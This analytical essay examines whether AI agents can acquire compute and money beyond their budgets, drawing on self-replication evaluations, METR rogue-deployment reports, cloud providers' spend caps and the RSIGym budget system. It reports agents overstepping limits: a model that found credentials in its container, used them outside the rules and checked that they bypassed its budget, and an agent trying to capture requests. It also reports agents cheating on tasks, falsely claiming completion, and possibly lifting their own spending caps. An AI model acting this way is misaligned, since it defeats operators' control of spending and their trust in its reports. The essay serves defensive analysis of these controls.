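Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to 18 December, so these results are now old for this field.

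The 11 evaluations behind the 60% cover stealing weights, installing copies and keeping access to machines as well as renting servers, so the figure is not a success rate for renting servers alone. It also isn't directly comparable with the earlier 15 out of 20, which counts task families that pass a threshold.

The Institute reports the resource tasks separately only in a chart of the five best models from the third quarter of 2025. These models did best at obtaining compute and money, and struggled to install copies on the machines and keep access to them, so the overall figure probably understates how good they were at the resource tasks.

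The Institute nevertheless judged that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". It pointed out that its tasks are simplified, and that a model copying itself in the real world would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A plan with six steps that each succeed 60% of the time would work about 5% of the time.

An agent that only needs more compute for its current job can follow a shorter plan than one trying to self-replicate. It doesn't need its own weights, since it can send work to a model that some company already runs, and it doesn't need to hide for months. If the plan had two steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed 36% of the time. The Institute's judgement is about self-replication, so it doesn't imply that models can't rent a server.

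### Indirect evidence from METR

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in November 2025 using a different method. It wrote that agents developed over the next six months were unlikely to be able to "acquire, maintain and defend" the resources they would need to operate independently of people. It based this on software tasks and did not test whether agents could obtain resources.

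The argument starts from a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An aggressive extrapolation put the horizon at 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought even 20 hours would be too little for an agent to survive on its own. METR added that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

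That six-month window ended in May 2026, and the method has since become harder to use. In June, METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the Codex session, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating on tasks counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider either number robust. It still believed that the model was not far beyond its competitors, but that is little evidence of whether the model can open a cloud account.

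In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

A human tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. This is a good way to find holes in a company's monitoring, but a skilled person's success doesn't show that a model would find the same holes.

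METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it has since evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and carried out a second exercise from August to October 2026, so the spring conclusion is dated. Both the evaluation and the exercise appear in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which recommends that developers also share evidence about incidents inside their companies. That evidence could show what agents do outside tests.

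### Ability when instructed

RepliBench instructs models to obtain resources, so it tests their ability to do so, not their inclination. The Institute reported in December 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models spontaneously attempting to replicate, but an agent can buy extra compute for a job without trying to replicate.

In its April post, the Institute had suggested that a lack of ability, rather than motive, might be the main barrier to autonomous replication. It cited experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their weights elsewhere. Those experiments show behaviour "under the right conditions", so the two statements don't contradict each other, but they leave open how often ordinary work creates such conditions.

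The scores may also understate or overstate ability. Some models in RepliBench noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or claimed to have finished without doing anything. A model that fails in this way might succeed in a real setting where it didn't suspect a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's software tasks suggests that a capable model might also pass a simulated sign-up by exploiting a flaw in the simulation, which would not show that it could sign up with a real provider.

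*AI Agent Economics* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether agents are inclined to acquire resources. It describes simulated worlds in which agents have limited resources and need energy to keep operating. Without any explicit economic instructions, the agents produced goods, traded and negotiated for access to opportunities. This behavior is suggestive, but the agents had few alternatives because they would stop running without energy, whereas an agent in an office can report that it has run out of budget.

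Researchers have also tested what agents do with money they already hold. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), agents bought data for a client, and some sellers asked to be paid again for data the agent had already bought. The agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. They weren't trying to acquire anything beyond their task, but paying twice would have wasted a good part of any budget.

### How firm are identity checks?

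A larger token allowance does not by itself get an agent through an identity check. In the table above, an agent with no chance of success per attempt would still have none after 25 attempts. Identity checks are therefore an attractive complement to caps, and the complete failures in RepliBench suggest that they worked in early 2025.

That result may not be reliable. The Institute called its check simple and expected models to do substantially better soon, because image generators had improved since it ran the tests. Its December report lists identity checks among the skills RepliBench covers but gives no separate score for them, so the models' strong results for compute and money by then could include progress on the check or come entirely from the other tasks.

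Real checks may well be harder to pass than the simulated one. METR expected that agents trying to keep resources would face fraud prevention teams and law enforcement, and would need to be far more reliable than they were. A test with a single pass or fail result doesn't capture the risk that a fraud team will reopen a case a week after the account passed its first check.

The Institute concluded that models would struggle to access the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". A person can remove this obstacle in a few minutes by opening an account for the agent. That person might be a willing partner or someone the agent has deceived.

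Payment looks like a weaker barrier than identity. The models handled cryptocurrency transactions well, but an agent would still need some coins to start with and a provider that accepts them.

In November 2024, METR's researchers found no decisive obstacle to rogue agents gaining large amounts of compute, for example by buying hardware or working through shell companies, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. They disagreed on whether agents with minimal abilities would reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 high-end AI chips.

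However, setting up a company and waiting for hardware take time, and an identity check can too. These obstacles may therefore do more to prevent fast acquisition than slow acquisition, even if determined agents can eventually get past them.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government require cloud companies to carry out know-your-customer checks, so that it can spot emerging risks from the most advanced models earlier. A scheme that covered only the very large amounts of compute these models need would not affect an agent renting five servers.

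The more serious limitation is that a check at sign-up identifies the customer but not whoever later places orders on the account. Sign-up checks are the best-tested obstacle, but an agent with a working credential doesn't need to sign up. In the Codex and DN42 cases, the developer or operator had already opened the account and arranged payment, and in the stolen-key cases, the thieves used their victims' accounts. A much stricter identity check at sign-up would not have changed any of these bills.

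### What the tests leave out about time and tokens

Neither the Institute's summary of RepliBench nor the self-replication section of its December report gives the time or tokens that models used on the resource tasks. According to the news site The Slop, Palisade Research reported in May 2026 that a model in a later test had broken into a series of machines and spread to four computers in 2 hours and 41 minutes, which is less than an hour per machine. Calculating leverage from this result would also require the model's running costs and a price for the machines.

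The AI Security Institute, introducing its 2026 post *More compute, more capability*, notes that standard evaluations limit an agent's compute and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. Evaluators usually want to measure the most a model can do, so they have reason to set the limit high. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest benefits beyond 5 million. Even at $1 per million tokens, 32 million would cost $32, more than three times the $10 allowance of the agent in the opening example.

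The software around a model also affects how much the model can do within a fixed allowance. In its cyber tests, the Institute improved this software and matched an earlier level of performance with about 13% of the tokens. If resource tasks saw the same reduction, a cap that once allowed one attempt would allow seven.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of leverage would give an agent an enforced token cap and a job that needs more compute than the cap allows. A simulated cloud company would offer servers at realistic prices. The experimenters would record how much of its cap the agent had used and how long it had been running when its first order went through. They would also record the hourly price and end time of each rental.

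Suppose an agent spends $0.40 on 40,000 tokens, at $10 per million, and after three minutes starts servers that cost $100 an hour. If the servers run for an hour, the agent's leverage is $100 ÷ $0.40 = 250. If only one attempt in ten succeeds and each attempt costs $0.40, the agent spends an average of $4 per success, and its leverage falls to 25. Reporting only the successful runs would therefore overstate the leverage tenfold.

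To learn about causes as well as speed, the experimenters could vary the following:

- **The allowance**, from too small for a single order to ample for the whole job. The earlier theoretical argument predicts the most orders in between. If agents still order servers when their allowance is ample, shortage is not the explanation.
- **The instructions.** Some agents would have orders to obtain more compute, some would have permission, and some would hear nothing about it. A last group would have an explicit ban.
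- **Access.** The agent might receive a key for the task, come across one meant for another program, or have to apply for an account.
- **The approval time**, from a few seconds to longer than the job lasts.
- **The usefulness of extra compute.** In some runs it would not help at all, as in the DN42 case, which would show whether agents can tell.

Some of the measurement tools already exist. *AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) records an agent's success together with its latency, cost, compute, memory and network use under declared budgets, then weights success by how much of the budget the agent used. For an experiment on acquisition, that weighting would have to include outside resources. Otherwise an agent that moved its work to rented servers would get the best score, because it would finish the job while using hardly any of its own budget.

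Choosing between simulated and real providers is harder. Agents sometimes recognise a simulation, and its designers decide how long a simulated company takes to approve accounts. But a test with real providers could spend real money and affect people who never agreed to take part. The Institute had such trouble in its cyber evaluations, where DataCentreNews UK reports that it had to work with GitHub to clean up what an agent had left behind and notify the affected users. The Institute is now adding live monitoring and reviewing its test designs so that containment doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

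As a compromise, people could open accounts at real cloud companies, time each stage of the approval, and build those delays into the simulation. This would show how much an agent could commit before it reached its cap or deadline, which RepliBench was not designed to measure. It would not test whether an agent could fool a real identity check.

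## Google Cloud's spend caps and the limits of other providers

With a traditional cloud budget, the provider emails the customer when spending reaches an amount the customer chose, but the servers keep running. In July 2026, Google Cloud introduced a spend cap that pauses certain services at the limit, and Amazon and OpenAI also launched hard limits that summer. All of these limits act after some delay, and each covers only part of what an agent could buy.

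### Budgets that only warn

Amazon's traditional tool is AWS Budgets. AWS updates its figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the threshold before the customer gets an alert. Customers can also ask for alerts based on forecasts, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, so an account opened last week for an agent would get no such alerts.

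Similarly, Microsoft's pay-as-you-go budgets for its Copilot assistant do not stop the service when spending reaches the limit, and the warning comes with a 24-hour delay, according to Topedia's *Microsoft 365 Pay-as-you-go budget limits in the Microsoft 365 Admin Center* (2025).

Mitchell (2026) points out in *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* that customers who wanted spending to stop often had to write their own scripts. A script that shuts everything down in response to a budget alert is an enforced limit, but it can't act until the alert arrives.

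### Why providers avoided hard stops

A hard stop can take a customer's working service offline. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) notes that the traffic that makes an app worth keeping online also uses up the budget. An online shop that goes over budget on its busiest day, for example, would usually rather pay the bill than close.

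OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that a hard limit can interrupt requests from real users. Microsoft's *Azure spending limit* tells customers to remove the limit if they have services they don't want disrupted, because reaching it stops their virtual machines and can erase settings such as network addresses. Stored files also cost money for as long as the provider keeps them, so the provider would have to delete the customer's data to stop every charge.

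A less flattering explanation is that providers earn money when customers overspend. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) argues that a provider that can remove a hard cap and later restore it, as OpenAI did, will do so to suit its own billing. Baker's employer, Torii, sells software-management tools and benefits if customers distrust providers' meters. The risk of interruption is real whatever the providers' motives, but it matters much less for an agent's batch job than for a shop. If the DN42 agent's servers had stopped after an hour, nobody would have lost a working service.

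### What Google's cap covers

Nambi (2026) announced the cap as a public preview on 28 July, in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, and suggested starting with test or development environments. The customer sets an amount per calendar month for one service within one project (Google's unit for grouping resources). Google sends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the amount, and blocks new use of that service in that project once spending passes 100%.

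Google Cloud lists four services eligible for spend caps. The Gemini API and Agent Platform provide AI models and tools for agents, while Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions run customers' programs on demand. Ordinary rented servers are not on the list, so a Google customer in the DN42 operator's position could have capped spending on the agent's model calls but not on the servers it ordered.

Some charges continue after the cap takes effect. Google finishes requests already under way and bills for them. It also keeps charging for persistent resources, such as running machines and stored data, and for capacity the customer has committed to buy at a flat rate.

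Each cap applies to one service in one project, so the caps add up, as separate allowances for each agent do. Ten projects with a $100 monthly cap on each of the four services could spend $4,000 a month without exceeding any cap. A new project has no cap until someone creates one.

Google uses fast cost estimates for some services, because the actual costs can take a day or more to appear on a billing report. Nambi promises that caps on AI services will trigger "within minutes". For services without a fast estimate, Google waits for the actual costs, so caps on them can take much longer to trigger. The estimates don't include discounts and credits, so a cap can trigger before the customer owes anything.

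Google Cloud acknowledges that it doesn't enforce spend caps instantly, and the customer pays for any overage. It advises customers to set the cap slightly below their true limit. The margin needed depends on how fast the agent can spend.

### $50,000 in under an hour

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that quickly ran up a large bill by mistake. A global financial-services company had assigned it to reconcile anomalies in an accounting ledger and let it read and change internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop also disrupted live business transactions.

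The case comes from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report, which Churchill cites through Help Net Security's coverage. The figures are best treated as approximate because they are round and the company is anonymous. It is unclear which API the agent was calling, and so whether Google's cap could have covered the charges.

The 15,000 calls cost $50,000, or about $3.33 each, nearly 14 times the average in the Codex session. The agent made just over four calls a second. If each took ten seconds, about 42 would have been running at once, so the agent probably wasn't waiting for each answer before trying again. Its hourly spending was within the range of the stolen-key cases, although nobody was reselling access and the agent had only one broken record to fix.

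Spread over a full hour, the charges come to $833 a minute. The agent took less than an hour, so its true average was higher. Multiplying this rate by the enforcement delay gives the overshoot:

| Delay | Source of the delay | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Assumption | $833 |
| 5 minutes | Assumption, one reading of Google's "within minutes" | $4,167 |
| 10 minutes | Assumption, a slower reading of the same phrase | $8,333 |
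| 30 minutes | Assumption | $25,000 |
| 8 hours | AWS's shortest usual gap between budget updates | $400,000 |
| 12 hours | AWS's longest usual gap | $600,000 |

The last two rows assume that the agent keeps running that long. In the real case it stopped within the hour, so a budget updated every eight hours probably would not have changed the bill.

At this speed, the delay matters more than the cap. The agent would have reached a $1,000 cap after 72 seconds, and with a ten-minute delay the final bill would have been $9,333. Lowering the cap to $100 would have reduced the bill only to $8,433, while halving the delay would have reduced it to $5,167. To keep the bill under $10,000 with a ten-minute delay, the company would have needed a cap of $1,667 or less, and with a delay of twelve minutes or more, no cap would have been low enough.

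The alerts would not have given anyone much time to react either. With a $1,000 cap, spending would have passed 50% after 36 seconds and 80% after 58 seconds, and the emails would have arrived later still.

For an ordinary stuck agent that spends $86 an hour, the same delay costs only about $14. The expensive cases need both a fault and a high rate of spending, and an operator can limit the rate separately:

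largest possible bill ≈ cap + highest allowed spending rate × enforcement delay.

If the company had restricted the agent to 60 calls a minute, the agent could have spent at most $200 a minute at $3.33 a call. A $1,000 cap with a ten-minute delay would then have limited the bill to about $3,000.

Churchill recommends checking each call against a cumulative budget before it goes out, and having the agent stop and ask for help when a tool fails. The second deals with the cause, but it relies on the agent detecting that it is stuck.

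### Amazon

AWS (2020) introduced "budget actions", which can do more than send alerts when a budget runs out. They can change what users or accounts may do, or act on running servers and databases. In one AWS example, a user who exceeds the monthly server budget can no longer start new servers. The customer chooses whether an action runs automatically or waits for someone's approval.

An automatic action enforces a limit, but it depends on the same slow budget data. At the DN42 agent's average of $272 an hour, a delay of 8 to 12 hours would have cost about $2,200 to $3,300. Blocking new servers would also have left the existing ones running. To stop those, the customer has to name specific servers, which is presumably impossible for servers that an agent hasn't ordered yet. If the servers belong to a group that AWS keeps at a set size, AWS replaces each one the action stops, unless a second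 action removes the permission to do so.

In September 2026, AWS began offering new customers a simpler limit, starting at $20 a month for each project. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops its resources. This limit is broader than Google's cap because it covers the project rather than a single service, and it would suit a task like the DN42 agent's well. AWS intends it for experiments and learning, and for production only where a brief pause is tolerable. Existing customers can't use it and have to keep using budget actions.

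On Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models, a single agent run stops by default after 75 rounds of reasoning and action or after an hour, according to AWS's *Observability and cost controls*. Customers can also set a token budget, but there isn't one by default, and none of these limits is in dollars. If the accounting agent had made one $3.33 call per round, 75 rounds would have cost $250. A round that sends a burst of calls could cost many times that, and the count restarts with each run.

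AWS added a dollar limit to Bedrock in December 2026. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, on a new gateway (a checkpoint that requests pass through) that gives each user, group or application a budget "enforced before a request ever gets to the model". Customers can choose an alert or an automatic stop. If the check works as Garman describes, it would remove most of the delay in the table above, though the exact price of a model call is unknown until the answer is complete.

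### Microsoft

Microsoft's Azure cloud has had a hard spending limit for years, but only for accounts that run on free credit. The limit is on by default and fixed at the amount of the credit, which is $200 for a new free account. When the credit runs out, Microsoft stops the customer's virtual machines and makes stored data read-only. Microsoft does not offer the limit to customers who pay as they go or have a commitment plan.

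An agent on a free account can therefore cost its operator little more than the credit. Once the credit runs out, the operator has to switch to pay-as-you-go pricing and remove the limit to continue, according to Microsoft's free-account terms. Even while the limit is in place, it doesn't cover most third-party products on Azure's marketplace, which Microsoft bills separately.

Paying Azure customers can set budgets that trigger an automated response as well as an email, according to the University of Illinois' *How do I set budgets in Azure*. The customer has to configure that response, as with Amazon's budget actions.

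Azure's spending limit has had delays too. Kakkar (2024), in *Help needed*, reported a cost of more than $200 on an account with $100 of monthly credit, after an email notice that the limit had been reached. An early trial described on Microsoft's site ran more than 200 hours over its allotment because the suspension came late. Microsoft did not charge for the excess, which would have cost $24.48. The same delay is riskier for Google's customers because Google bills them for this kind of overrun.

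### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's hard limits, which date from 22 July 2026, can apply to a whole organisation or to one project. Once tracked spending reaches the limit, OpenAI answers further requests with an error until someone raises or removes the limit or the next month begins. OpenAI says a small amount of extra use can get through before the errors start, but it doesn't say how long that delay can be.

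These limits restored a cutoff that OpenAI had earlier replaced with alerts. Baker dates the removal to 2026, but ea016 complained about it in October 2025 in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*. Customers' reports conflict, possibly because OpenAI withdrew the limits gradually.

Until the limits returned, the only remaining ceiling was the monthly usage limit that OpenAI assigns. According to ea016, this limit was $200,000 for the largest accounts, which the accounting agent would have taken four hours to spend. OpenAI moves organisations into higher tiers as they spend more, which raises the limit.

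Customers can cheaply test whether a spending limit works. A user in *Project limits not being respected* gave a test project a $1 budget and exceeded it. The user received a warning email, but the requests continued. Repeating this test whenever a provider changes its billing pages would cost a few dollars a year.

According to Baker, Anthropic introduced a tool on 2 July 2026 for managing its enterprise customers' spending limits. Baker also mentions a budget for individual sessions, and the dollar cap in Anthropic's agent software works on a similar scale.

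Baker contrasts limits on each run with limits on a billing period. A limit on each run doesn't cap the daily total, while under a cap of $300 a month, a single bad run can spend the whole month's budget. At the accounting agent's rate, that would take 22 seconds.

| Limit | What it counts | When it acts | At the limit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project, per month | Within minutes for AI services, later for some others | Google blocks new use until someone lifts the cap | Rented servers, storage, other services and projects |
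| AWS budget with an automatic action | Whatever costs the customer selects | After a budget update, usually every 8–12 hours | AWS removes permissions or stops named servers | Servers the action doesn't name |
| AWS project limit | One project's costs before tax, per month | No published delay | AWS pauses the project | Other projects, existing customers |
| AWS limits on an agent run | Rounds, time and, if set, tokens | During the run | The run stops | Dollars, anything the agent has ordered, later runs |
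| AWS Bedrock gateway | Model spending by user, group or application | Before each request, according to AWS | Alert or automatic stop | Purchases that bypass the gateway |
| Azure spending limit | Use of free credit | After a delay | Microsoft disables services | Paying customers, most marketplace products |
| OpenAI hard limit | API spending by organisation or project, per month | Shortly after tracked spending reaches the limit | OpenAI refuses requests | Other companies' services |
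| Anthropic's agent software | Model spending in one run, including helper agents | After each response | The run stops | Servers and other paid services, later runs |

The last column shows why choosing the best limit in the table isn't enough. Like the programs in the Codex session, an agent with keys to two companies can keep working through one after reaching its limit at the other.

### Refusing an order before it costs anything

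A provider can avoid overshoot altogether by refusing an order before the work starts, which is easiest when it knows the price in advance. Amazon's quantum-computing service, for instance, rejects any task that would exceed the remaining budget, according to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025). A provider can't know the total price of a server rental in advance because nobody knows how long the server will run.

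AWS can enforce permissions without price data. If the agent's key can't start servers, AWS refuses every request to start one, including the first. But someone has to decide beforehand what the agent will need.

If the key has to be able to start servers, a quota limits how much the agent can spend before a slow budget action takes effect. Five of the DN42 agent's planned servers would have cost about $10.80 an hour. With a quota that held the agent to those five, a budget action that stopped them 12 hours late would have allowed an overshoot of about $130. Without the quota, the same delay at the actual rate would have cost about $3,300.

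Quotas can change, however. AWS can now monitor some quotas and request an increase when an account nears the limit, according to *AWS News You Can Actually Use In 2026*, on the blog of the consultancy FivexL. An operator who relies on a quota to contain an agent should leave this feature off.

A prepaid balance without automatic recharge also limits total spending. OpenAI refuses requests once the credit is gone, though it may process a small amount of usage beyond the balance. Microsoft's monthly credits for software developers likewise stop working once they run out, until the next month. The operator's loss is limited to roughly what they paid in, even if nobody configures a budget correctly.

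Limits that check every request can still fail. The rate limits described in AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* let requests through if the checking service is unavailable. AWS presumably chose this so that a fault in that service doesn't shut down customers' applications, and it warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. An operator whose main worry is a runaway agent would want requests blocked by default when the checking service is unavailable.

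### What a declined card does not stop

Giving the provider a card with a low limit doesn't reliably cap spending, because the limit restricts what the bank will pay and the provider can still supply more than that.

Microsoft may test a customer's card when usage passes a threshold. If the bank declines, Microsoft asks for a working payment method to continue. By then the agent has already used the services, and the customer owes for them. A provider that charges only at the end of the month might not discover the problem for weeks. Someone whose card has a $100 limit could therefore owe $5,000, and the servers would run until the provider suspended the account or someone shut them down.

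With prepaid credit, a declined card does help, because the provider can't sell the next top-up. The agent can still spend the existing balance.

### Who can lift the limit

A spending limit can't reliably stop an agent that has permission to remove it. Anyone with the Project Owner role can lift Google's cap with a click, and OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a single command that deletes the organisation's limit with an administrator key. An agent with either form of access could remove its own limit, whether to continue its task or because it mistook the limit for a fault.

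People can also undo the protection by accident. If someone lifts Google's cap to get a paused application working and leaves the amount unchanged, the cap won't trigger again for that service until the next month, even if the loop that used up the money hasn't been found. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps and restarts any service they were blocking.

AWS lets only a project's owners manage its new spend limit. But in the same simplified set-up, coding agents can configure access between services for the customer, and Help Net Security advises reviewers not to assume that a person chose those permissions. Before relying on any of these limits, an operator should check that the agent cannot use its key to change billing settings or to give itself permission to change them.

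## RSIGym: a research budget checked before each job

Most commercial spend caps count charges only after the customer has incurred them, so they act late. An operator who controls everything the agent can buy can instead check the budget before each purchase. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a system, in which an AI agent researches how to improve another model, usually with a budget of $500.

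The research agent prepares training data, trains the target model on it, and rewrites the program that connects the model to its tools. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, which has CPUs but no GPUs. It sends heavier jobs to five services that train models, run the target model, provide answers from leading models to use as training data, evaluate the results, and supply extra sandboxes.

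### One job, step by step

The platform holds the credentials for the companies that do the actual computing. The agent has only a single key for its own run, and an authorisation service keeps the budget and permissions attached to that key. A training job goes as follows:

1. The agent sends the training service its data, its settings and its key.
2. The training service asks the authorisation service whether the key permits this job and whether any budget remains. If not, the job doesn't start.
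3. Otherwise the training service starts the job with an outside provider and immediately gives the agent a reference for it. The agent can then do other work, including submitting more jobs.
4. While the job runs, it reports its accumulated cost.
5. When the job finishes, the training service records the cost with the authorisation service, and the agent's balance falls.
6. If the budget runs out first, the platform stops the job.

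The agent can look up its balance at any time, but the limit applies whether or not it does. Meng and colleagues call the budget control "fail-closed", which normally means a system refuses requests when it can't complete a check. AWS's gateway rate limits don't work this way.

### What the check guarantees

The check prevents any job from starting once the budget is spent, but a job can still cost more than the amount left when it starts. For example, a job that starts with $1 remaining can cost $40.

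Stopping training runs midway keeps this overshoot small. If training costs $20 an hour and the platform takes a minute to stop it, the overshoot is about 33 cents. Evaluations can take hours too, but Meng and colleagues mention stopping only training runs. An evaluation makes many separate calls to the target model, so it would also stop soon after the money ran out if the platform checked each call. Meng and colleagues don't explain whether the platform does this.

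The experiments provide little evidence of how well the cutoff works, because the agents left so much money unspent. Across the 30 main runs, they used about half of the $15,000 available. In four further runs with $1,000 each, no agent spent the full amount. In one of these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 spent $868.65, compared with $440.11 under the smaller budget, and got a lower score. The drop may be due to chance, since there was only one run at each budget.

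### Five jobs on one balance

Jobs that run at the same time can cause a much larger overspend if the platform deducts costs only when jobs finish. Suppose an agent has $100 left and submits five $40 jobs within a minute. The balance is still $100 at each check, so all five jobs start and the agent spends $200.

With n jobs that cost c each and a balance of B,

overspend = n × c − B

whenever the result is positive. The check doesn't limit n, because it only establishes that some money is left. Fifty such jobs would overspend by $1,900.

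For training, RSIGym's running cost reports could help limit overspending. If the authorisation service adds them up and stops all five jobs when the total reaches $100, the agent overspends very little. But each job then stops halfway, at a cost of $20, and the agent may have paid $100 for five unfinished models.

Khan's method avoids both problems by reserving an upper estimate of each job's cost before the job runs. When the job finishes, the service charges the actual cost and releases the rest. In the example, the first job reserves $40 and leaves $60 available. The second leaves $20, and the service refuses the third.

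| Rule | Jobs started | Jobs finished | Spent | Overspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance, charge on completion | 5 | 5 | $200 | $100 |
| Check the balance, add up running costs, stop at zero | 5 | 0 | about $100 | almost none |
| Reserve $40 before each job | 2 | 2 | $80 | none |

The service has to make these reservations one at a time, as in Khan's test of agents that share a budget. It also has to stop any job that uses up its reserved amount, in case the calculation was wrong.

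Reservations leave money idle, especially when costs are hard to predict. If the estimate is five times the actual cost, which is within the range of Khan's default, a $40 job would reserve $200 and couldn't start with $100 left. Training costs should be easier to predict, since the service knows the dataset size and the number of passes over it before the job begins.

Meng and colleagues describe a check before each call, a charge after it, and jobs that run in parallel, but they don't describe any reservation. An overspend like the one in the example therefore seems possible for any work that the platform doesn't stop midway. Their released code may handle this case better than the paper explains. The problem arises only near the end of a budget, and an operator of a $500 research run could probably tolerate it.

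### A key in the agent's container

The budget check works only if the agent must get every useful resource through a service that charges for it. Although one set of credentials was within the agent's reach, RSIGym comes close to meeting this condition because the agent never holds the credentials for the training and evaluation providers. Drexler's idea of a separate service that supplies resources would protect against unplanned purchases in the same way.

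The team paid to run the research agent, which is itself a model, separately from the $500 budget. The credentials for this were in the agent's container. In one run, Opus 5 found them shortly after it started and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It compared its balance before and after the requests and confirmed that they didn't count against the budget. The experiment's rules allowed it to use only one outside model to help produce training data, and only through the service that charges the budget.

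The budget system did not stop this. A separate agent monitoring each run reported the requests to the team, who ended the run and excluded it from the results. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, using about 102,000 tokens worth $0.06. The amount was small because the team stepped in early. How much the agent could have spent depends on those credentials' limits, which the paper doesn't give.

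A smaller budget would not have limited the requests, because they did not count against it. The visible balance is meant to help agents plan, but it also let this agent find out what the budget did not count.

The case resembles the Codex session, in which an agent also found a key it could read. The evidence of inclination is stronger here because the researchers recorded the run themselves and the agent's balance checks make an innocent mix-up less likely. But this is a single run, and the team reports no similar use of credentials in the study's 13 other runs with Opus 5.

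In one of those 13, which had no internet access, the agent tried to direct an evaluation job to a program in its own sandbox that would have recorded the incoming requests. The platform's network rules blocked this automatically. The team could have protected the credentials similarly by keeping them outside the container, where a program would forward the agent's requests only to the one model it needed.

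Some useful resources are free by design. An agent can write training examples itself instead of buying them from another model, and neither its own thinking nor calculations on the container's processors count against the budget. Meng and colleagues count use of the target model, answers from other models, and training as spending. They don't list time in the extra sandboxes, so the budget may not limit that either.

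### What one unit can buy

A dollar budget suits RSIGym because services do nearly all of the expensive work. AgentSLABench, an August 2026 benchmark by Madiraju and Madiraju, instead runs each agent in a container with fixed limits on processors, memory and time, and with network access either on or off. The travel-planning task, for example, allows four processors, 8 GB of memory and 600 seconds. The container software enforces the limits, and an agent that exceeds them fails the task.

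This limits how much the agent can compute inside the container. Four processors running for 600 seconds provide 40 processor-minutes. But 12 of the 16 tasks allow network access, which an agent with a suitable key could use to start work outside the container.

AgentSLABench also measures what the agent spends on calls to outside models, but this only affects its score. Under the scoring formula, an agent that succeeds at twice its cost budget still gets half marks, although the paper's discussion states that any overspending scores zero. The task list doesn't include dollar budgets. The results also do little to test the limits, since the agents stayed far below them. For example, the travel planner typically finished in 4.1 seconds.

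*R³-Bench* deducts one unit for each counted command. A command counts if it runs a program, does a calculation or processes text, even if it fails. Writing a file or recording an answer uses no units, and neither does any amount of thinking between commands. After the units run out, the agent can still submit answers it has already found.

For a set of six maths problems, the tighter setting capped Claude Opus 4.8 at one unit, about 20% of what it had used without a cap. It could still use that unit to run a script that tried thousands of candidate answers. A cap that allows this is reasonable for a benchmark that studies how models divide their effort between problems, but it would be a poor way to contain an agent.

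To see how much the unit matters, suppose an agent can use a single command either to run a script that sends 1,000 files to an outside model or to run a long calculation on its container's four processors. At 24 cents per file, the average price of a request in the Codex case, the script costs $240. If it sends 20 files at a time and each request takes ten seconds, it finishes in 500 seconds.

| What the cap counts | Sending 1,000 files to an outside model | Calculating on four processors |
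|---|---|---|
| Commands | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Time and processors in the container, with a limit of 600 seconds | 500 seconds, little processor use | Stops after 600 seconds |
| Dollars spent through charging services | $240 | $0 |
| Dollars spent through charging services, when the agent uses another key | $0 | $0 |

A dollar budget of $100 would stop the first action partway, and the container would stop the second. A cap on commands would stop neither unless the agent had already reached it. An operator worried about both actions needs the dollar budget, the container limits, and a network rule that prevents the agent from using another key.

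### Can agents predict their own costs?

An operator can also tell the agent its budget and rely on the agent to stay within it. This only works if the agent knows roughly how much of the budget its work will use. Lin, Wang and colleagues found in *BAGEN* (June 2026) that leading models are bad at estimating this.

The researchers first recorded agents working on tasks without a budget. They then showed the same model its own record up to some turn and asked how much more of a resource it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible. The tests covered five models and four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, searches for information, software repairs, and running a simulated warehouse. The models estimated their own token use in the first three, and money, time and storage space in the warehouse.

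In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, on the warehouse task, where the true cost fell within its predicted range 50.2% of the time. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating, with a correlation of about 0.35.

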